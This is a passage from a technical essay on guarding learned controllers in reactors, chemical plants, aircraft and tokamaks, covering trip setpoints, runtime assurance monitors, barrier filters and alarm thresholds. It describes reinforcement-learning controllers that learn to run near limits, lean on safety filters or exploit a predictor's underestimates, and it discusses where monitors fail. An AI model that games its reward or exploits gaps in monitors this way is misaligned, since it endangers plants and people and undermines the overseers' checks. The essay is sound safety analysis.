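Learned models also seem to make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a set of 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A plant that buys better models from different suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

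A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how closely the forecasting errors of three companies' models moved together and found an average correlation of 0.77. If the errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts reduces the typical error by only:

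1 − √((1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3) = 8 percent

Averaging three models with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 42 percent. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, and averaging three forecasters at a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by about 32 percent.

These three studies tested language models on questions, and plant controllers may behave differently, though the reactor experiment's results hint that they behave similarly. The researchers added a check that rejected a network's output whenever a simulation predicted that it would break the limit. The check rejected almost the same share of steps, about 1.6 percent, for all four designs, even though some imitated the slower controller much better than others. Beja-Battais and colleagues suggest that every design fails in the same few hard situations. Equal rates don't prove that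 the check rejected the same steps for each design, but Knight and Leveson also proposed hard cases as one explanation for their results.

Shared errors are a particular problem when a model supplies an estimate to a trip. Engineers often train several networks and use their disagreement to estimate error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that closely correlated networks can give a small error estimate for a wrong answer. In some cases, disagreement does track error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a correlation of 0.995 between the two in one robot model, after allowing for speed and difficulty. But the correlation would be just as high if the disagreement were always a tenth of the error, and a setpoint calculation needs the size of the error in psi.

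### What does a passed test prove?

A pressure channel has only one input, and calibration tests it over the part of the range that the trip uses. The reactor networks had 52 inputs. Testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each input would take 2⁵² tests, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

Repeating the same tests over the years wouldn't reveal much either. Repeated tests can detect drift in a transmitter because its as-found setpoint moves as its parts age. A network's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, so it will always give the same outputs for the same test inputs. The as-found record would therefore show zero drift, even if the plant had aged until those inputs no longer resembled its real condition.

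An engineer could instead treat the model as a device that either works or doesn't, and count failures. As in Wilks's formula, a model that fails with probability p on each demand has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent ones. With 95 percent confidence, the engineer can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5 percent. The boundary is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An engineer needs about 30,000 demands without a failure to claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the boundary between safety integrity levels 3 and 4. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000.

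Published tests are far smaller. The best-documented configuration in Alhazmi's experiment kept the plant running in all 39 episodes, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7 percent. Those episodes consisted of 13 scenarios, each run with three patterns of measurement noise. If repeating a scenario with different noise adds no information, the bound rises to about 21 percent. Knight and Leveson's worst program failed about one test in 104, and a program with that failure rate has a 14 percent chance of passing 200 tests.

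At 41 trips a year, the whole American reactor fleet would take more than 700 years to accumulate 30,000 real demands. Beja-Battais and colleagues needed about 20 seconds for each simulated 48-hour run, so 30,000 runs would take about a week on one processor core.

The test runs also have to represent the conditions the plant will meet. Suppose an improved network passed 30,000 familiar runs but still failed three quarters of those with a sudden reversal. If reversals occurred in 1 percent of real runs, the network would fail in 0.75 percent of all real runs, 75 times the rate the test seemed to establish. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also concluded that experiments can't justify assuming that separate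 programs fail independently at the low failure rates this reliability requires.

These tests are needed mainly for a model that decides when to shut the plant down. If a model only runs the plant and the safety analysis doesn't rely on it, nobody has to prove that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

### Running close to the trip

An ordinary pressure controller holds a fixed target inside the normal range. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is adjusted by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. If the reward rises with output, and higher pressure allows more output, the reward may be highest just below the pressure limit.

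*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that maximises reward while keeping the average of some unwanted quantity, such as time spent in a hazardous area, within a limit. The paper proves that if every controller that would be best without the limit exceeds it, then the best permitted controller's average is exactly at the limit.

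Suppose a permitted controller uses 80 units of a budget of 100, and the best unrestricted one would use 180. A mixture that follows the unrestricted controller in a fifth of its runs uses an average of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 180 = 100 units. The mixture is still permitted and earns more reward than the first controller, so the first controller, which left 20 units unused, wasn't the best permitted one.

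The budget in this theorem is an average, so the theorem doesn't imply that the plant will sit at its trip setpoint. Training may also fail to reach the best controller. In the one task that Fan and colleagues tested, a simulated navigation problem, two existing methods stayed well within the budget, and only their new method, which they designed to approach the limit, stayed near it.

A controller can also learn to rely on the safety equipment behind it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with a suitable filter to block unsafe actions, a policy trained without regard to safety can perform as well in the long run as one trained with it in mind. But the plant may then rely on the filter more often. More frequent demands would also matter for a trip like the one on the petrol tank, whose target assumed one demand in ten years. If a learned controller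 needed that trip ten times a year, the tank would overflow once in 500 years instead of once in 50,000, even though the trip is just as reliable.

A trip also stops production, so training that counts this loss rewards a controller for avoiding trips. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that trained together with a filter and learned tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Alhazmi's language models, which had no training on the plant, also stayed well below the trip threshold. In the episodes that would otherwise have tripped, the main configuration let the pressure peak at 2,774 kPa on average, compared with 2,797 for a conventional advanced controller and a trip at 3,000. It gained the extra margin by feeding the reactor about 19 percent less of one reactant. Whether a learned controller pushes toward the threshold therefore depends on what its designers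 reward or ask for.

Optimisation can also turn random measurement errors into a bias. Suppose a controller compares ten operating points with the same true pressure and independent errors, and picks the one with the lowest reading. On average that reading is about 1.5 standard deviations too low. The same effect made the highest calculated fuel channel power an overestimate in the CANDU analysis, but here it is dangerous because the true pressure is higher than the reading suggests.

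### People and ordinary software

Many of these assumptions also fail for human operators, such as the supervisors at Buncefield. Their errors depend on the situation, a crew that trained together may share a misconception, and someone can pass every examination and still misread a real accident. Ordinary software has similar weaknesses, as the 27 student programs showed. Regulators still license plants that depend on operators and software, so rejecting a learned model merely because an assumption fails for it would be inconsistent.

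This is a good argument for letting a model run the plant. The safety analysis only had to show that the protection system could cope with mistakes by operators or control software, not that either was reliable. A learned controller can be treated the same way if engineers can bound the harm it could do. It might also reduce the number of trips, but Alhazmi didn't compare the language models with human operators, and the models intervened needlessly in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, though only one of those interventions caused a trip.

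The argument is weaker for a model inside the protection system. Conventional trip software often does little more than compare a reading with a stored number, and an engineer can inspect every step. The engineer can also repair a fault without affecting the rest of the program. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in their programs, corrected them all, and could switch the corrections on and off to study their effects.

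A neural network has to be retrained, which may change its output on any input, including ones it used to handle well. In the reactor experiment, changing only the random seed changed the share of unfamiliar runs that stayed within the limit, with a standard deviation of 6 to 12 percentage points depending on the design.

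## Can a fixed trip guard a learned controller?

Engineers can keep the same trip when they replace or retrain the controller only if they derived the setpoint without relying on how the old controller behaves. This is easy to get wrong because an analyst's worst case may assume behavior of the old controller that nobody wrote down.

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m. A pump raises the level by at most 0.05 m per second, the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, and the level gauge can be wrong by 0.2 m. As with the delay allowances in an accident analysis, the analyst assumes that the level keeps rising at the full rate until the valve has closed:

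trip level = 10 − (0.05 × 20) − 0.2 = 8.8 m

The tank also has a second pump, which the old controller never ran with the first. A learned controller that earns reward for filling quickly may run both, raising the level at 0.10 m per second. If the gauge reads 0.2 m low, the true level is 9.0 m when the trip acts, and enough liquid enters to raise it another 2 m before the valve closes. That would take the level to 11 m, so the tank overflows. To prevent this, the trip would need to be set at 7.8 m.

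The setpoint has to follow from what the pumps, pipes and valve can do, even if the learned controller has never run both pumps in a year of service. That record covers only the conditions so far, and the next retraining could change the controller's behaviour. By the same standard, the trip at 8.8 m was already wrong under the old controller, because it relied partly on that controller running one pump at a time.

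The trip could also stay at 8.8 m if a restriction in the inlet pipe limited the flow to that of one pump, or if a reliable interlock stopped the pumps from running together. Penalizing the controller during training for using both pumps would not justify keeping the trip there, because it only makes the dangerous command less likely.

### Runtime assurance

A trip usually shuts the plant down. In runtime assurance, which is more general, a verified backup takes over from an untrusted controller and may keep the plant running. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while a system was running.

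Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats these steps many times a minute or faster:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the plant's state one step later if the command goes ahead.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the plant within its limits from that state.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command to the plant. Otherwise the switch gives control to the backup.

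Suppose the monitor on the tank runs once a second, the gauge reads 7.75 m, and the controller outputs a command to run both pumps. The level would rise 0.1 m before the next check and up to another 2 m while the valve closed. Adding the 0.2 m gauge error to the reading and both rises gives 7.75 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 2.0 = 10.05 m, so the monitor rejects the command. With one pump, the total is 7.75 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 9.0 m, and the monitor accepts it.

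Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the controller. The backup doesn't have to do the controller's job. On the tank, it only has to close a valve. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between backup and controller fundamental to Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can change the controller without repeating the verification, which is a large advantage when the controller is a network they may retrain every month.

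The standards body ASTM turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The 2017 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, also covers other aircraft functions and lists machine learning among the technologies it is meant for. Its "predefined bounds" correspond to a safety limit, since crossing them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. Its "trigger threshold" corresponds to a trip setpoint. The designer must account for every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery, and should keep false alarms to an acceptable rate.

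The 2021 standard has no equivalent of the 95/95 criterion. It calls for margins that keep the aircraft within its bounds, but its requirements don't prescribe how to calculate them. Its structure is similar to that of setpoint methods, but it covers measurement error in less detail.

### Finding the boundary

A plant can be within its limits when it is already too late to save it. At a true level of 9.5 m with both pumps running, the tank is still half a metre below the rim, but it will overflow even if the valve starts to close at once. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. For the car, the boundary between safe and doomed states is:

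speed² = 2 × greatest deceleration × distance to the wall

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the plant crosses the safety boundary. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses two regions for this, one inside the other. The optimising or learned controller works in the inner region. When the plant leaves that region, the backup must take over before the plant leaves the outer region.

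One way to find the boundary is reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the plant could reach from its current state. The basic condition is that every path the plant could follow under the backup stays within the limits and ends in a state the backup can maintain indefinitely. For the tank, that state is a closed valve and a steady level.

"Every path" has to include those that could result from errors in the model. If the two pumps can deliver 5 percent more than their rating, the level rises by up to 2.1 m instead of 2.0 m while the valve closes. With a backup that took five times as long, the same 5 percent would add half a metre. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so a fast backup allows a less cautious boundary. Engineers can do the calculation in advance for a simple plant, but for a complicated one the monitor may have to do it during operation,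 and finish before the plant's state changes enough to make the result out of date.

The other common method, the control barrier function, replaces the prediction with a test of how fast the plant is approaching the boundary. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. In its simplest form, with a positive constant α, the condition on every command is:

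rate of change of h + α × h ≥ 0

Far inside the region h is large, so it may fall quickly. On the edge it may not fall at all. For the tank, h can be the distance from the measured level to 9.8 m, which leaves 0.2 m for gauge error. The condition then becomes:

filling rate ≤ α × (9.8 − measured level)

With α at 0.05 per second, the controller may fill at 0.10 m per second until the level reaches 7.8 m, but must slow to 0.05 m per second by 8.8 m and 0.02 m per second by 9.4 m. A filter can apply this rule by selecting the permitted command closest to the controller's own, which slows the filling gradually, whereas a trip would stop it.

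Engineers also have to prove that a permitted command always exists. At full flow, the permitted rate falls by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 m per second every second. A valve that steadily shuts off the flow from both pumps over 20 seconds can just match that. If the valve took 5 seconds to start closing, it could not reduce the flow in time, and the filter would have to start slowing the flow earlier.

The filter lets the operator use nearly 2 m more of the tank than a fixed trip at 7.8 m does. But if the filter failed at 9 m and the controller ran both pumps, the tank would overflow. To gain the extra height, engineers therefore have to verify the filter to the same standard as the protection system. If the fixed trip is the only verified protection, it has to stay at 7.8 m, and the operator can't use the tank above that level.

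### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

One of the best-documented runtime assurance systems guards a human controller. US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, since 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery and compares that path with a terrain map plus buffers. If the path meets the terrain or its buffer, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The designers chose a single fixed manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots recognised from their training.

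In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor was still shouting at him to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

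Earlier attempts had failed partly because of false alarms. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. The warnings couldn't help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off too.

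The developers therefore limited how early the system could act. They defined the time available as zero at the moment when a recovery started then would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds and counted any automatic recovery that began with less time available as free of nuisance.

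Like the water level that starts NuScale's emergency cooling, this threshold has limits on both sides. The errors in position, terrain and predicted path must total no more than 1.5 seconds. The student's aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so 1.5 seconds equalled over 1,300 feet of altitude. In a shallow descent at 100 feet a second, it would equal only 150 feet, and an error of that size in the terrain map could use up the whole allowance.

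The official priorities for Auto GCAS were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. It does not act during landing or refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow. It also does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a sudden 5 g pull-up based on a faulty navigation signal could itself destroy the aircraft. Reactor designers, by contrast, often treat a failed channel as a trip signal, because dropping the rods is nearly always safe.

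Auto GCAS would work in much the same way with a learned pilot. ASTM's 2021 standard classes the human pilot as the "unassured function" in its ground-collision example, and its other examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight control. But parts of the F-16 system were designed for a human pilot. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, select a mode with smaller buffers, or turn the system off, and designers would have to prevent a network from doing any of these. The 1.5-second limit also came from human comfort. A network has no comfort threshold, so designers could allow earlier recoveries if the interruptions were acceptable for the mission.

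A learned pilot might also need the system more often. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal crashes in which a controllable aircraft hits the ground. If that meant a 2 percent chance of failing in each dangerous dive, the system would fall in the lowest of the safety integrity levels used in process plants. It would still be a large improvement for pilots who very rarely need rescuing, but a learned pilot that needed rescuing every week would lose an aircraft about once a year.

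In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) argue that research on ground collision avoidance has paid too little attention to preventing nuisance interventions. These are especially hard to prevent with barrier functions, because a filter that intervenes gently has to start earlier than one that intervenes forcefully.

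### Trials in working plants

In July 2026 researchers reported that a learned controller had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), computers in Idaho sent commands through a cloud service in Virginia to an auxiliary rod in the reactor. The team started with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model. The system smoothed out small power fluctuations without anyone moving a rod on site, and the reactor's own safety controls could override it throughout.

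*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same rod, as part of a separate testbed in the reactor pool. The rod contains indium foil, and moving the rod changes the neutron population slightly. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and outside commands can reach only the testbed.

The Purdue team measured that effect by moving the rod in small steps while an operator compensated for each step. This is like measuring how fast both pumps can fill the tank. The measured curve and the top speed of the rod's motor together determine the most that any command could do to the reactor, however badly the network behaved. Idaho National Laboratory doesn't report how long the trial ran or how steady the power was, so the trial is stronger evidence for the arrangement than for the controller.

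A learned controller that moved a reactor's main controls would be harder to bound. *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes a network that rotates control drums, cylinders with a neutron absorber on one side, to make a simulated reactor's power follow demand. To bound it, an analyst would have to assume that the network could turn the absorbers on all the drums away from the core together at full speed.

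Chemical plants have used learned controllers for longer. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its reinforcement learning controller after the controller ran a distillation column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported in October that several learned agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator, checked them, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that they would work with its safety functions.

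In its initial figures, Yokogawa reported that Fadhili used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The company doesn't say how often the safety functions had to act or whether they run on equipment separate from the control system, both of which a safety analyst would need to know.

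### Hazards beyond the boundary

ASTM's 2021 standard counts a condition as covered only if a monitor can detect the problem there and a backup can correct it. Suppose the tank's gauge works between 1 and 9 m, and the valve can prevent an overflow from any reading below 7.8 m. Coverage then runs from 1 m, the gauge's lower limit, to 7.8 m, the valve's upper limit, so a better gauge could extend coverage only at the lower end.

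A learned controller could also cause damage that no instrument measures. For example, it might save energy by rapidly heating and cooling a vessel until the metal cracked from fatigue. A temperature trip would not act, because the temperature would stay within its limit throughout. Engineers would have to count the temperature swings or physically limit how fast the heaters can work, but they would first have to think of the hazard. A conventional controller that holds a steady temperature avoids the hazard even if nobody has thought of it.

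Other plants have no safe state to fall back on. An aeroplane can't stop in flight the way a car can on the road, so designers may use circling in clear air as the backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe safe orbits that serve the same purpose for spacecraft. An aeroplane can only circle until its fuel runs low, so this backup gives somebody time to find a runway. Similarly, a reactor is safe after a trip only while cooling continues.

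For systems like these, the monitor can store a complete safe path before it accepts each new command. If the backup later fails to find a better path, the system follows the stored one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the program proposing the paths then needs no guarantee and could even be a neural network, as long as a verified monitor checks every path.

Two backups can also conflict. One published design for unmanned aircraft gives priority to avoiding the ground when the aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, so it may cross the airspace boundary. Combining the two recoveries can avoid this, but makes the system more expensive and slower to develop. A plant with many trips has the same problem if a learned controller can bring it close to several limits at once, in combinations that the old controller never produced.

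### More frequent demands

A fixed trip may protect against any single command from the controller and still be inadequate if those commands often require the trip to act, as the petrol tank example showed for equipment failures. Measurement error can matter even more than how often the trip must act.

If the 0.2 m allowance for the gauge is a two-sided 95/95 figure and both pumps are running at every demand, the trip at 7.8 m will be late on about 2.5 percent of demands. That is one late trip in 400 years if there is one demand every ten years, or one every four years if there are ten demands a year. If the errors follow a bell curve, engineers could reduce the chance of a late trip to 1 in 5,000 per demand by raising the allowance to 0.36 m and lowering the trip to 7.64 m. But few plants have enough data to know the shape of the curve that far from its centre.

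The safety integrity levels quoted for the petrol tank also don't apply to a trip that acts every month. Such a trip is in effect part of the control system, and engineers have to assess it by its hourly failure rate.

Engineers can put a second layer, such as a barrier filter, between the learned controller and the trip. If the filter caught 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, a controller that would have tripped the tank ten times a year would trip it once in ten years. This calculation assumes that the filter and the trip fail independently, which they won't if both read the same gauge.

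The backup also needs a rule for when to return control. If it does so as soon as the plant is back inside the boundary, the learned controller may drive the plant straight out again, and the rapid switching can wear out valves and pumps. ASTM's 2021 standard directs designers to prevent this switching. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and some other systems wait for a person to reset them. Waiting for a reset reduces production but gives staff a chance to find out why the controller went wrong before it does so again.

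Hobbs and colleagues and the ASTM standard both warn against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor controller. This warning is compatible with the claim that the protection works with any controller, because the mathematical guarantee covers only a model of the plant. A poor controller places more demands on the protection, and each one is another chance for the real plant to differ from the model.

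### When the boundary is too cautious

A monitor can also be so cautious that the learned controller rarely runs. If engineers didn't know how fast the two pumps could fill the tank and assumed 0.20 m per second, the trip would fall to 5.8 m. An operator who normally keeps 7 m in the tank could then hardly use the controller.

The mathematics can have the same effect even when engineers know the plant well. Hobbs and colleagues analyze a weight on a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. The allowed states form a square, and their first method proves safe an ellipse covering about 69 percent of it. The loss can grow quickly with the number of variables. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79 percent of it, but the equivalent ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25 percent of its box. Some of the excluded states are unsafe, but a verified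 region of that shape could also exclude most of the states in which the learned controller would be useful.

Simulating the backup from the plant's current state usually gives a larger region, but it takes more computing and depends more on the model. The two controllers can also communicate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary takeovers. The paper proposes closer cooperation in how the system perceives its surroundings. Information sent only to the learned controller can't weaken the backup, but if the learned controller also sends information to the monitor, engineers have to show that a wrong message can't move the boundary outwards.

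## Can a trip be set on a learned model's output?

The tank's trip works because a gauge can measure the level and an engineer can calculate the highest safe level. Operators of fusion experiments face a danger that no single instrument measures. They know many warning signs, but the same signs also appear in runs that end safely. Several experiments therefore use a model trained on past runs to produce a danger score, and shut down when the score crosses a threshold, as an ordinary trip does with an instrument reading.

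### What a disruption is

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for fusion. Operators run it in pulses called shots, most of which last seconds. Sometimes the confinement suddenly collapses, an event called a disruption. According to *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques*, the plasma first loses most of its energy in about a millisecond, and then its electric current dies away over a few to a few hundred milliseconds. The heat can damage the inner wall, and the collapsing current puts large forces on the vessel.

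If an alarm comes early enough, a mitigation system can end the shot less violently. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, will fire fragments of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma. *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy* (Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues, 2025) describes 27 injectors that can deliver this material about 17 milliseconds after a trigger. At ITER's highest currents and energies, the system has to cut the forces on the vessel by a factor of 2 to 3 and the heat loads by at least 90 percent, according to *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2025).

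### Choosing the alarm threshold

The model's score usually lies between 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold catches more disruptions but causes more false alarms, as with any setpoint. Analysts count a disruption as detected only if the alarm comes before a deadline, often 40 milliseconds before the disruption in recent tests.

Meeting that deadline is harder because many alarms require the score to stay high for several readings, so that one noisy value can't end a shot. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024) describes such a rule in DisruptionBench, a public dataset from three tokamaks. If the score has to stay high for 10 milliseconds and the injectors need 17, only 13 of the 40 milliseconds remain for taking the measurements, running the model and cooling the plasma.

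An alarm can also come too early. Mitigation ends the shot, so triggering it a second before a disruption may lose useful plasma time or a chance to avoid the disruption. A very early alarm can also mean that the model is reacting to something harmless.

Analysts disagree about what counts as a false alarm. On the European tokamak JET, *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) tested a hybrid detector that missed no disruptions but gave as many false alarms as the network alone. Some of those alarms came close to a real instability that didn't end in a disruption, and the false alarm rate fell when the researchers counted them as correct. Counting them that way may be fair if the alarm prompts a gentle correction, but if it ends the shot, the operator still loses a shot that would not have disrupted.

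The same rates can also have different consequences on different machines. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) reports that APODIS, an earlier predictor at JET, had a success rate of 85.38 percent, a false alarm rate of 2.46 percent and an average warning time of 350 milliseconds. Suppose a machine runs 10,000 shots and 1 percent of them disrupt, which is about the goal that *Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) sets for high currents and energies. A predictor with APODIS's rates would catch about 85 disruptions, miss 15 and stop 244 safe shots, so about three in four of its alarms would be false.

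Under the cost rule for needless trips, losing 244 shots to soften 85 disruptions could be justified. The 15 missed disruptions are the greater problem, because physicists planning for ITER have estimated that it can tolerate about one unmitigated disruption in 10,000 shots at full current. If 100 of those shots disrupted, prediction and mitigation together would have to work 99 percent of the time.

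### From one machine to another

Operators can't learn from disruptions on ITER the way they have on smaller machines. *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning* (Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang, 2019) tested whether a neural network trained on one tokamak would work on another, using data from JET and from DIII-D, a smaller tokamak in San Diego. It measured the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen disruptive shot higher than a randomly chosen safe one, given only data up to 30 milliseconds before the disruption. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

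| Training data | Test data | Best older method | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D | DIII-D | 0.937 | 0.922 |
| JET with its carbon wall | JET with its later metal wall | 0.893 | 0.952 |
| JET | DIII-D | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| DIII-D | JET | 0.616 | 0.836 |
| DIII-D and a few JET shots | JET | 0.851 | 0.911 |

The network had no advantage on familiar data, but it transferred much better. The last row matters most for ITER, because a few shots from the new machine recovered much of the lost performance. But a good ranking doesn't determine where to set the threshold. If every score on the new machine were 0.2 higher, the ranking would be unchanged, but an alarm set on the old machine would go off far too often.

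Later work reduced the amount of data needed from the new machine. *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) transferred a predictor from J-TEXT to EAST, both in China, and used only 110 EAST shots to put the signals on a common scale. It counted warnings that came less than 30 milliseconds before a disruption as misses.

Results from September 2026 show that setting a threshold is hard even on a single machine. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, trained and tested several kinds of predictor separately on DIII-D, EAST and the American tokamak Alcator C-Mod. They chose each threshold so that about 1 percent of safe calibration shots raised an alarm, then applied it to new shots. They scored the alarms by combining the share of disruptions caught in time with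 the share of alarms that were useful. The best average scores were 0.308 on C-Mod, 0.384 on DIII-D and 0.781 on EAST. A predictor that raised no false alarms but caught only 24 percent of disruptions would also score 0.384.

EAST's higher score may reflect its higher disruption rate rather than a better predictor. Almost a third of the EAST shots ended in disruptions, compared with 14.5 percent at DIII-D, and useful alarms are easier to raise when disruptions are common. At ITER's intended disruption rate of 1 percent, the same predictor would score lower.

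The alarm score also depended heavily on the random seed used in training. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained their best DIII-D design with three different seeds and got scores of 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613, although all three versions ranked the shots fairly well. An engineer would reject a transmitter whose performance varied that much between units. The way the training data were labelled also made a large difference. With the same data and network, the average alarm score on DIII-D rose from 0.13 or less to 0.384 when the label changed gradually with the time left before a disruption instead of switching at a fixed moment.

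Other researchers have used learned predictions to steer the plasma instead of ending the shot. In 2024 a Princeton-led team reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had avoided tearing instabilities, a common cause of disruptions, at DIII-D. Its training rewarded higher plasma pressure as long as the chance of an instability, as predicted by a second model, stayed below a threshold. Like a controller that picks the operating point with the lowest pressure reading, this controller could favour conditions in which the predictor underestimates the danger.

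A newer Princeton system, PACMAN, combines several learned models in a loop that takes about 20 milliseconds. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* reports that it completed five experiments on a working tokamak. In one, it predicted an instability 200 milliseconds ahead and prevented it, according to Darth Sahara's *Термоядерный реактор в США предсказал нестабильность плазмы за 200 миллисекунд* (2026). A 20-millisecond loop is too slow for the earlier example, where only 13 milliseconds were left, but it is fast enough for steering when the warning comes 200 milliseconds ahead.

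### A threshold from ranked scores

Split conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold on any model's output without knowing how its errors are distributed. For an alarm, it has three steps:

1. Train the model on one set of runs, then freeze it.
2. Give the frozen model n other runs that ended safely, and record the highest score it produced in each.
3. Sort those n scores and set the threshold at one of them, for example the highest.

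If the alarm requires the score to stay high for several readings, the number to record is the highest level the score held for that long.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the next safe run comes about in the same way as the calibration runs, so their order carries no information. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. If the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, and ties are negligible:

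chance of a false alarm = k ÷ (n + 1)

If the threshold is set at the highest score from 19 safe runs, the chance that a new safe run exceeds it is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. The figure is the same for a poor model, because the calculation uses only the order of the scores.

That 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have drawn. If all 19 scores happen to fall in the lower 95 percent of the population, the threshold is too low and the true false alarm rate exceeds 5 percent. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 percent.

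To be 95 percent confident about the rate itself, the engineer needs enough runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. Wilks's formula gives the number, which is again 59. If the threshold is the highest score from 59 safe runs, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of future safe runs will exceed it. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) describes the method as a "conditional" version of Wilks's predictors. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) calls the guarantee on average marginal coverage and the one with a stated confidence a tolerance region, the idea also behind the 95/95 criterion for transmitters.

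Tighter bounds need more runs:

| Error rate to bound | Runs needed for a bound on average | Runs needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

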